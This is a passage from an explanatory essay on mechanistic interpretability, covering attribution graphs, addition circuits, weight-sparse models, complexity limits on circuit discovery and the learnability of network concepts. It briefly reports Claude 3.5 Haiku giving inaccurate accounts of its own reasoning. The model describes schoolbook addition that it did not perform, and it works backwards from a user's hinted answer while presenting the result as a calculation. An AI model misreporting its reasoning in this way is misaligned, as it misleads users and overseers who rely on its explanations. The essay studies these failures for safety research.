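Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". A weaker path also leads directly from "Dallas"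 to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59, and its attribution graph has parallel paths leading to 95. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path deals only with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so together the two paths give 95.

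The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up weighted inputs before it applies its threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same numbers in the same positions. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose answers are 4 and 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The same kind of reasoning showed why a weighted sum can't compute "exactly one of the two".

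Experiments on the model mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path broke down but the size estimate remained. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92. The model answered 91, so the graph doesn't capture everything.

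The explanation also applies beyond written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 + 9" feature was active when the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the citation shows that it involves addition, so someone who had understood only the written sums could easily have missed this.

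Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, including a rough estimate in place of the carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. Even a clear explanation from a model therefore can't replace studying its arithmetic.

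### How other language models add

Other researchers have described addition in language models quite differently. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier work into two camps, one that finds an algorithm and one that finds a collection of rules of thumb.

Kantamneni and Tegmark belong to the first camp. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they describe how models place numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. A number's position along the spring gives its size, and its position around circles gives remainders, such as the last digit. The model manipulates the helices for a and b to construct one for a + b, according to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors. This method resembles the Clock, which researchers had proposed for networks trained on modular addition.

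Nikankin and colleagues take the other view in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a number falling in a certain range or ending in certain digits. No single neuron computes the sum, but enough of them raise the probability of the right answer for the model to produce it. They call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

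The two accounts are closer than they seem, because a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers contains the same information as the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found features that look much like the heuristics, but they also see these features as rough and precise versions of the Clock's calculations. Some of the features don't fit the helix, though. One responds to results that begin with 95, a pattern that isn't a regular wave. They admit that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some may be side effects of the way the model represents numbers as waves.

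*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes another division, with separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. *Close enough?* notes that this division can occur even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. It also reports that when one model adds very long numbers, its mistakes tend to be off by one, because noise pushes the model's internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

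Models may also use similar representations differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves in the number representations of every language model it examined. Only some training conditions also produced a structure that makes a number's remainder after division easy to calculate with a weighted sum. Finding the same waves in two models therefore doesn't show that they add in the same way.

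Addition is about the easiest case for this kind of research, because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and researchers can test a feature on all of them. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled the features from ordinary texts alone. For example, they thought the "6 + 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". Nobody can draw up a complete table of cases to catch such a mistake in a feature related to refusing requests.

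### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They acknowledge that the examples in the paper are the best cases, and that even in these, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the difficulty comes from quantity. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active for each token. After the program removes the unimportant parts, a graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Cutting further reduces how much of the important input the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, the score on a measure of this fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

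But much of what the graphs leave out would still be missing if someone read every node. The transcoder's output differed from that of Claude 3.5 Haiku's real neurons by 21.7 percent on a standard measure of error. Error nodes supply the missing numbers, but nobody can say what those numbers mean. The model refused one request for malicious software in which the user had jumbled the letters. Almost all the nodes for the jumbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the reason for the refusal.

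The graphs also don't explain attention. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and a later sentence reaches "Aunt", a language model will predict "Sally". Attention finds the earlier "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt", but the graph takes the result of attention as given, so it shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model picked the answer marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

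A larger transcoder reduces the error but also makes the features narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, because the transcoder had divided "say 'during'" among several narrower features. The features became narrower still as they made the transcoder larger. The number of features researchers have to work through therefore depends partly on the transcoder and is not a fixed property of the model.

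Finally, a transcoder may imitate a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. When the researchers changed a feature, the graph predicted the effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. The graphs are good evidence for steps that someone has tested in the model, and weaker evidence for everything else.

In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, which reported that sparse autoencoders were less useful than the team had hoped. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples, detected harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user request better than the autoencoder's features did. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probe's result suggests that the autoencoder had lost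 or scattered information that the original activations contained. It doesn't show that the features are wrong, and a probe explains even less of a model's arithmetic than they do.

### Models with most of their weights removed

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that complete Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The most extreme models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron had very few connections.

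They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The whole circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The model then closes the quotation with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. This description explains the arithmetic down to the individual weights,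 without an intermediate model that might work differently.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Attention averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later step produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, although the researchers had never looked inside them for it.

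*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. This supports the idea that some confusion comes from having too few neurons. Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the weights in ordinary models.

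The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, for training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues studied three small circuits by hand, and each took about a day even though they had chosen ones that looked simple. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers think it would be hard to find that circuit without already knowing the task.

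Researchers have also tried to link a weight-sparse model to an ordinary one by training translations between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became more likely to use the other mark. These results are preliminary and concern behaviours that were already easy to describe.

### Splitting the parameters

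*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which Sharkey discusses on AXRP, proposes splitting a model's parameters into components. It argues that because gradient descent sets the parameters, describing them should come closer to what the model does than describing its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the original method of estimating which components matter, because estimates of that kind are often poor.

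In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the approach for the first time to a complete language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split each table of weights into simple pieces, each of which reads one combination of activations and writes one combination. In the nine-parameter network, for example, the four weights from the inputs to h1 and h2 form a single piece, which reads x1 + x2 and passes it to both neurons.

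Removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need should make little difference to the output. An algorithm searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change. This makes the method less likely to create a separate piece for every sentence it has seen, because if several of these narrow pieces did the same job, switching them on together would make the result too large.

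The split produced about 10,000 useful pieces, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method up to eight times as much capacity, the number of pieces it used hardly changed, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to capacity. If this holds for larger models, the number of parts researchers count would depend on the model and not on their tool.

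The pieces often make sense. Some respond to words such as "and" and "or", and others to forms of the verb "to be". In attention layers, most pieces are spread over several attention heads, which helps explain why studying one head at a time can be confusing. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's parameters by hand to change how it predicts words for emotions, and the edit worked as expected.

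Much is still missing from the rebuilt model. With all its pieces switched on, it predicts text as well as the original did after 82 percent of its training. With only the pieces identified as necessary, the figure drops to between 8 and 12 percent, depending on the threshold the researchers use. Because models improve fastest at the start of training, this large drop corresponds to a smaller change in the model's average error, which rises from 2.71 to about 3.0. When an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, a much larger model, the equivalent figure was 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the two models may have differed in how efficiently they learned from their training.

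The strict test also has limits. The split model's predictions were tolerable after 20 rounds of the search for harmful combinations but useless after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a correct split would have to survive every such attack, so it is unclear how much this failure matters. Their method describes parts of the model's actual arithmetic, but they have traced only a few behaviours from beginning to end, including the choice between "his" and "her" and the closing of brackets.

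### Words that a model is about to use

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which covers much larger models but explains less of their arithmetic. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which identifies the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, even if it doesn't. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers measure how a small change in the activations affects the model's later output and average the effect over many contexts. If a pattern of activations generally makes the word "France" more likely later, the lens labels the pattern "France".

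Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on a model that anyone can download.

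The second finding matters more to the question of whether the arithmetic is intelligible. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. The lens shows intermediate results that have names in ordinary language. It does not show how the model calculates them, or anything the model never puts into a form it could express. A person who watched the J-space during a long piece of reasoning might follow the argument quite well and still not know how the model arrived at any single step.

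### Full or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether they should still try to understand whole models. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and his colleagues announced that they had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team would start from practical safety problems, use the simplest method that works and measure success on concrete tasks. ARC still wants full explanations, starting with small networks.

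The case for Nanda's position is that a partial explanation can be useful now. An engineer who wants to know whether a model relied on a hint in the question doesn't need to know how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard calculation and an answer that a user claimed to have worked out. The graph showed the model working backwards from that answer, while its written reasoning presented the result as a calculation. The researchers established this without explaining the rest of the model.

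The case against partial explanations is that nobody knows what they have missed. A graph may show the path from a hint to an answer but omit another path through the error nodes. For a guarantee about rare cases, the missing part may matter more than the explained part.

Gao and colleagues think it would take too many resources to understand everything that a leading model does. They suggest that researchers could instead train a weight-sparse model to match it on one narrow and important subject, such as deception, and then try to explain that part completely. This would take fewer resources, but researchers would have to decide in advance which inputs belong to the subject.

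Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be so large that people might need AI systems to make sense of them. If so, size would be the main remaining obstacle once the parts were intelligible. But they also think capable models might do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Small circuits for brackets and quotation marks can't show which is true, because the researchers chose those tasks for their simplicity.

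## Limits proved in complexity theory and cryptography

Nobody has proved whether capable language models have simple descriptions. But cryptographers and complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem requires, have proved many results about analyzing programs in general and some about finding circuits in neural networks. Most of these results describe how the work grows with the size of the program, so they bear directly on the claim that the only obstacle to understanding a large network is the amount of arithmetic.

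### A password checker

A website can check passwords without storing them. It stores a hash, which is a number it computes from the password using a public procedure. When someone logs in, the website applies the same procedure to what they type and compares the result with the stored number. Programmers choose a one-way procedure, which is easy to run but which nobody knows a feasible way to reverse.

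Suppose the program accepts a single password of 20 random letters and digits. Anyone can read every line, see what each line is for and work through a run, but they can do little better than guess which password the program accepts. There are about 7 × 10^35 possible passwords, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 2 × 10^16 years to try them all.

The program can be short. Consider one that accepts a number x if x divides N exactly and lies strictly between 1 and N. If N is 2,021, a person can soon work out by hand that it accepts 43 and 47. If N is the product of two random primes of 300 digits each, a run still takes only one long division and two comparisons, but no known method would let an ordinary computer find an accepted number in a reasonable time.

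In both programs the obstacle is the number of possible inputs, not the number of steps in a run. A reader with unlimited time would overcome it, but would not necessarily settle whether Antihydra ever halts.

Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Cryptographers trust the functions they use because decades of attempts to reverse them have failed.

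### Programs made unreadable on purpose

A programmer could also write the password checker readably, as "accept the word if it is *swordfish*". The version with the hash behaves the same but hides the word. Cryptographers use the term obfuscation for rewriting a program so that it still does its job but becomes unintelligible.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no single method can rewrite every program as a "virtual black box". A person reading the text of such a program could feasibly work out only what they could also work out by running it.

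The idea behind the proof uses two programs. One returns a secret answer if it receives a secret password, and zero otherwise. The other takes a program as its input and checks whether that program returns the secret answer when given the secret password. Anyone who has the text of both, however scrambled, can feed the first into the second and see that it accepts. Without the text, a person who can only run the first program on chosen inputs would have to guess the password. The text therefore reveals something that no feasible amount of testing would. For the programs in their full proof, Barak and colleagues show that a person can quickly reconstruct the original source code from any program that computes the same function.

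This is mildly encouraging for mechanistic interpretability, because it shows that seeing inside a program can reveal more than any number of trial runs. But Barak and colleagues admit that their programs are "somewhat contrived". Under widely believed assumptions, some of them are circuits with a fixed number of layers in which each unit compares a sum of its inputs with a threshold. Such circuits resemble simple neural networks, but training would not produce these particular ones.

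Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that when two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. For example, two of the earlier small networks compute "exactly one of the two", one by counting and correcting and the other by detecting each input without the other. After obfuscation, no efficient test should reveal which method the original network used.

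For a function this small, an obfuscator could print the table of four answers, which anyone can read. Barak and colleagues use a similar approach to show that slow obfuscators exist. Their obfuscator goes through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the right function. The result doesn't depend on how the original circuit worked, but it may still be easy to understand. They also proved that an efficient obfuscator of this weaker kind would hide about as much as any other obfuscator could.

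For almost two decades, it was unclear whether efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved that they do if four well-studied assumptions are true. In their survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022), they need only three. One is that nobody can efficiently remove random errors from certain coded messages, a problem with roots in the 1950s. The construction is still too complex for practical use, and a quantum computer could break it. Cryptographers have also proved related results about neural networks.

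If the assumptions hold, there are some programs in which anyone can check every step, but nobody can feasibly find out which method the program came from. A reader with limited time may therefore understand each step of a program without being able to understand the whole.

It doesn't follow that trained networks are like this, because obfuscators are designed to remove the traces of a method and gradient descent is not. A program can also look impossible to understand when it isn't. Jain and colleagues report that participants in a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation methods broke all 97 entries before it ended.

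### What worst-case hardness means

Complexity theorists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. For the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum, no known method is fast on every list. A list of 300 numbers can be split in about 10^90 ways, while the cube of 300 is only 27 million.

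This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists therefore believe no fast method exists.

Such results concern the worst case. Assuming that P and NP differ, they rule out a method that is fast on every list, but a particular list may still be easy. For example, if exactly one of the 300 numbers is odd, their total is odd, so anyone who notices this can tell in seconds that no equal split exists.

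### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied this kind of analysis to neural networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons, which language models also contain. They treated a circuit as a set of neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same answer as the whole network with all the other neurons removed.

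A network that combines the two methods for "exactly one of the two" can illustrate this:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h4 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = 0.5·h1 − h2 + 0.5·h3 + 0.5·h4

The answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.25. Without h3 and h4, the outputs for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so all the answers are still right. The circuit of h1 and h2 is therefore sufficient.

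A circuit may also be sufficient for some inputs but not others. By itself, h1 gives the right answer for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for (1, 1) the output is 1 when the answer should be "no". Researchers who test a circuit in a large network on only a sample of inputs can likewise miss the inputs for which it fails.

This network has only 15 sets of one or more neurons, so trying them all is easy. A network with 300 neurons has about 10^90 such sets. Adolfi and colleagues proved which questions about circuits have a method that is much faster than trying every set. In the table, "hard" means that no method is fast on every network unless P equals NP.

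| What researchers want to find | For one input | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that are sufficient by themselves | Hard | Probably harder still |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the answer | Hard | Hard |
| At most k neurons whose activations, copied from another run, bring that run's answer with them | Hard | Hard |
| Neurons that respond to one given set of inputs but not to another | Fast method exists | Unknown |
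| A sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable | Fast method exists | Unknown |

The first three problems remain hard in general even when a network has few layers. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several kinds of approximation are intractable too, so it doesn't help to look for a circuit that is only close to the smallest. Even counting the sufficient circuits is hard, so researchers can't easily find out whether a search is likely to find one by chance.

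The last problem in the table is easy because it requires finding only one neuron. A program can remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is indispensable to the circuit that remains, although others in it may be unnecessary. For the input (0, 1), removing h2, h3, h1 and h4 in that order leaves h4 as the circuit. If the program removes h4 before h1, it ends up with h1 instead.

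Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known circuit-finding algorithm also removes one component at a time. They think this is why such algorithms often produce circuits that are interesting but contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### Why trained networks may be easier

Theorists usually prove that a problem about networks is hard by showing how to translate a known hard problem into a network. Anyone who could quickly find the circuit in that network could also quickly solve the original problem. The proof requires only that such networks exist, and training may never produce them.

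The network that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons, which can form about 10^154 different sets. Nanda and colleagues did not need to search through these sets, because most neurons each follow waves of a single frequency and the researchers could sort them by frequency. They did not prove that their circuit was the smallest possible, but an explanation can be clear even if it includes a few unnecessary neurons.

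Some of these results can also be worked around in practice. The problem of finding a sufficient circuit for one input can be converted into satisfiability, a standard logic problem. Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve many large examples. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the version covering all inputs cannot be converted this way, unless complexity theorists are wrong about how the two problems are related. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the related goal of finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

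Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They cite studies in which different search methods found different circuits, or found circuits that did not behave like the full network. This evidence is not strong, because a problem that is hard in practice would produce such results, but poor search methods or networks that contain several equally good circuits could also produce them.

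### More than one correct explanation

An exhaustive search of the four-neuron network shows that six of the 15 nonempty sets of neurons are sufficient for all four inputs. Two of these sets, h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, contain no unnecessary neuron. A researcher who found the first would report that the network counts and corrects, while a colleague who found the second would report that it detects each input without the other. Each could remove the rest of the network and show that the remaining circuit gets every answer right.

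A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Someone might describe h1 as "at least one input is 1" and h2 as "both inputs are 1", and say that the network outputs "yes" if the first is true and the second is false. This logical description fits all four inputs as well as the counting description does.

Researchers look for explanations in two main ways. Some find a circuit and then work out what it does, and they may have to choose among several circuits and several interpretations of each. Others start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that carries it out, and they may find that several algorithms fit or that one fits in several places.

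Even if an explanation only has to let people predict and control what the network does, it matters that the two researchers have different ones, because each would make a wrong prediction about a damaged network. The first would expect the network to fail without h1, but h2, h3 and h4 still get every answer right. The second would expect no harm from removing h2, but the network then answers "yes" to (1, 1). Only someone who knew about both circuits would get both cases right.

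Stricter tests can therefore eliminate some rival explanations. Testing the circuits inside the whole network, not just in isolation, shows that each researcher has found half of the truth. A different experiment distinguishes the counting description from the logical one. In the original nine-parameter network, h1 is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). Replacing the 2 with the 1 during the run on (1, 1) lowers the output from 0 to −1, as the counting description predicts. The logical description predicts no change, because under it both values mean "at least one input is 1".

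Several accounts may still fit the experiments, and then people need other grounds for choosing among them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework of explanatory virtues for comparing mechanistic explanations. Sometimes the competing accounts turn out to be versions of a single, more general account, as McCracken and colleagues argue about the Clock and the Pizza. This may settle the disagreement at the general level, but anyone who wants to know what a particular neuron does will still have to choose between the versions.

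### A reason for every coincidence

A list of whole numbers may have 10^90 possible splits into two groups, but if exactly one of the numbers is odd, the total is odd and no split can give equal sums. If every list that can't be split equally had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal coNP. This would mean that whenever "yes" answers to a question have short proofs, "no" answers do too, which most complexity theorists don't believe.

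The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a weaker and more plausible idea in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that when an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

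ARC's conjecture, published in 2025, makes this precise for reversible circuits. These are not parts of neural networks but chains of simple operations on bits (0s and 1s), each of which can be undone. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time and receives C and a string of advice, such that:

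1. For every C with property P, some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About a thousand should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^445. But a circuit that flips every bit has property P for an obvious reason, since it turns the zeros at the end into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has it for some reason that V can check, even if that reason is much less obvious.

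If condition 2 covered every circuit without the property, instead of only 99 percent of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. In ARC's version, V can make some mistakes. The advice only has to provide evidence of a kind that doesn't exist for most random circuits, not a proof that C has the property.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. There is little evidence for it. Eric Neyman, who works at ARC, reports experiments in which small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure that explained it. But small circuits may not be typical. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* derives much stronger versions of the conjecture from a weak one and an additional assumption. This would make a proof more valuable but no easier to find.

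Some coincidences are just luck and need no further explanation. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, explains that if it takes 10 bits to single out a possibility, there are about a thousand possibilities of that kind, and if each has a 1 percent chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck. The principle is meant for coincidences that luck can't explain in this way.

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network predicts text far better than a random one, which also seems too unlikely to be luck. But the conjecture is about reversible circuits, and nobody has shown that it applies to trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose random neural networks as another setting for it. They prove that the outputs of very wide random networks are nearly independent of one another exactly when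 the neurons' rule is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs that follow a bell curve. The max rule averages about 0.4, so it meets this condition only with that amount subtracted. The result gives researchers a baseline of networks without special structure, against which a surprising property would stand out.

Even if a similar conjecture were true of language models, people might not be able to understand the reasons. A reason of polynomial length is short compared with a list of all possible inputs, but it could be longer than the network. ARC thinks a length roughly proportional to the size of the circuit is probably enough. For a network with a trillion parameters, that could still mean a trillion symbols. ARC also says it is not looking for explanations that humans can understand.

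The conjecture is compatible with the results on obfuscation, because a reason may exist even if nobody can find it. Suppose someone obfuscates a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason. The original circuit and a record of the scrambling would serve as advice, because V could repeat the scrambling and compare the results. Someone with only the scrambled circuit might never find that advice.

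### Which limits depend on size

The results on one-way functions, obfuscation and circuit finding don't seriously hinder understanding a very small program, just as a two-digit code is easy to break by trying all 100 possibilities. The 432-parameter network that ARC could not fully explain has 16 neurons, which form 65,535 sets of one or more. Testing each set on a thousand lists would take about 400 billion operations, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes. The difficulty of searching for sets of neurons therefore isn't what makes that network hard to explain.

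For large programs, these results make volume a serious obstacle, but the volume is mostly the number of passwords, inputs or sets of neurons to try. The claim that there is only too much arithmetic is about the number of steps in a computation, but even a program that does a single division can have too many possible inputs for anyone to search.

Having several correct explanations is a problem even with four neurons. A reader with unlimited time could test all 15 sets of neurons and would still find two circuits that are each sufficient on their own. To decide whether one of them is "the" explanation, or whether a good explanation has to include both, the reader needs a view about what an explanation is for.

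## Whether networks use concepts that humans lack

A short, correct explanation can mean nothing to a reader who lacks the concepts it uses. For example, a chess beginner may not understand the explanation that White wins by zugzwang. They first have to learn that zugzwang is a position in which every legal move makes things worse for the player whose turn it is. A large network might likewise have a short description that puzzles people because it relies on concepts they don't have. This possibility is the main alternative to the claim that networks are hard to understand only because they contain so much arithmetic. O'Gieblyn's comparison of algorithms with an alien God is an extreme version of it.

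### Shared, learnable and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi sort a network's concepts by whether people have them or could acquire them. They use "alien" only for concepts that people could never understand. The three kinds call for different evidence:

| Kind of concept | People | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | already have it | They can predict which new inputs will activate it |
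| Learnable | lack it but can acquire it | They fail this test at first and pass it after teaching |
| Alien | can never acquire it | Teaching keeps failing, which is never conclusive |

The last row is the difficult one. If a lesson fails, the concept may be alien, but the examples may also have been badly chosen or the pupils may have needed more time. Even when pupils improve, they may have done so simply by practising the task. To show that they learned the concept, they should improve more than others who spent the same time on unrelated examples.

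A concept can also be unlearnable merely because its definition is long. Suppose a feature is active whenever an input meets any of 10,000 unrelated conditions, each of which is easy to understand. Nobody could keep that concept in mind, but the obstacle would be its length. An alien concept would be one that people could not understand even with notes, computers and plenty of time. Examples are hard to give because describing such a concept would require understanding it.

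### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can always find an account they understand. This conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence if it belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class" and its structure implicitly contains knowledge of how things work. The weak version claims this only for "most important behaviour".

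Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch suggested that minds may be similar, so that any mind above a certain level can understand any other of the same class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that people have less memory, speed and attention than future AI systems may have. The strong version of the idea therefore assumes that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

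Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version. If the concepts that matter most to a network's algorithm are alien, nobody can state that algorithm in terms people understand, however good researchers' tools become. They conclude that a convincing argument against the weak version should lead researchers to consider working on something else.

This seems right if the goal is a full explanation, but less so if the goal is more modest. A weighted sum of activations can detect harmful requests even if nobody understands the features behind it. The weak version might also be true but not enough for safety engineers, who worry about rare cases.

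Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class. If the class is defined to contain only intelligences that people can understand, the principle is trivially true. Even if the strong version is true, it means only that an explanation exists. People may have no feasible way to find it, as with an obfuscated program.

They also concede several limits that would remain even if the principle were true:

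- The best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do.
- Every method brings in assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the activations. It may miss concepts that the network represents differently.
- An explanation of a model may not explain a system built around it. A program that combines several models with search tools can behave in ways that no single model accounts for, much as studying one bird may not explain the movements of a flock.
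- Facts about small parts may not lead to an explanation of larger ones. Physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of heat from the laws of particles.

Researchers who look for features that resemble human concepts will tend to find those and overlook the rest.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a network's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in the program that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

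They treated a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying v by the activations entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one that its search had rejected. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, that satisfied

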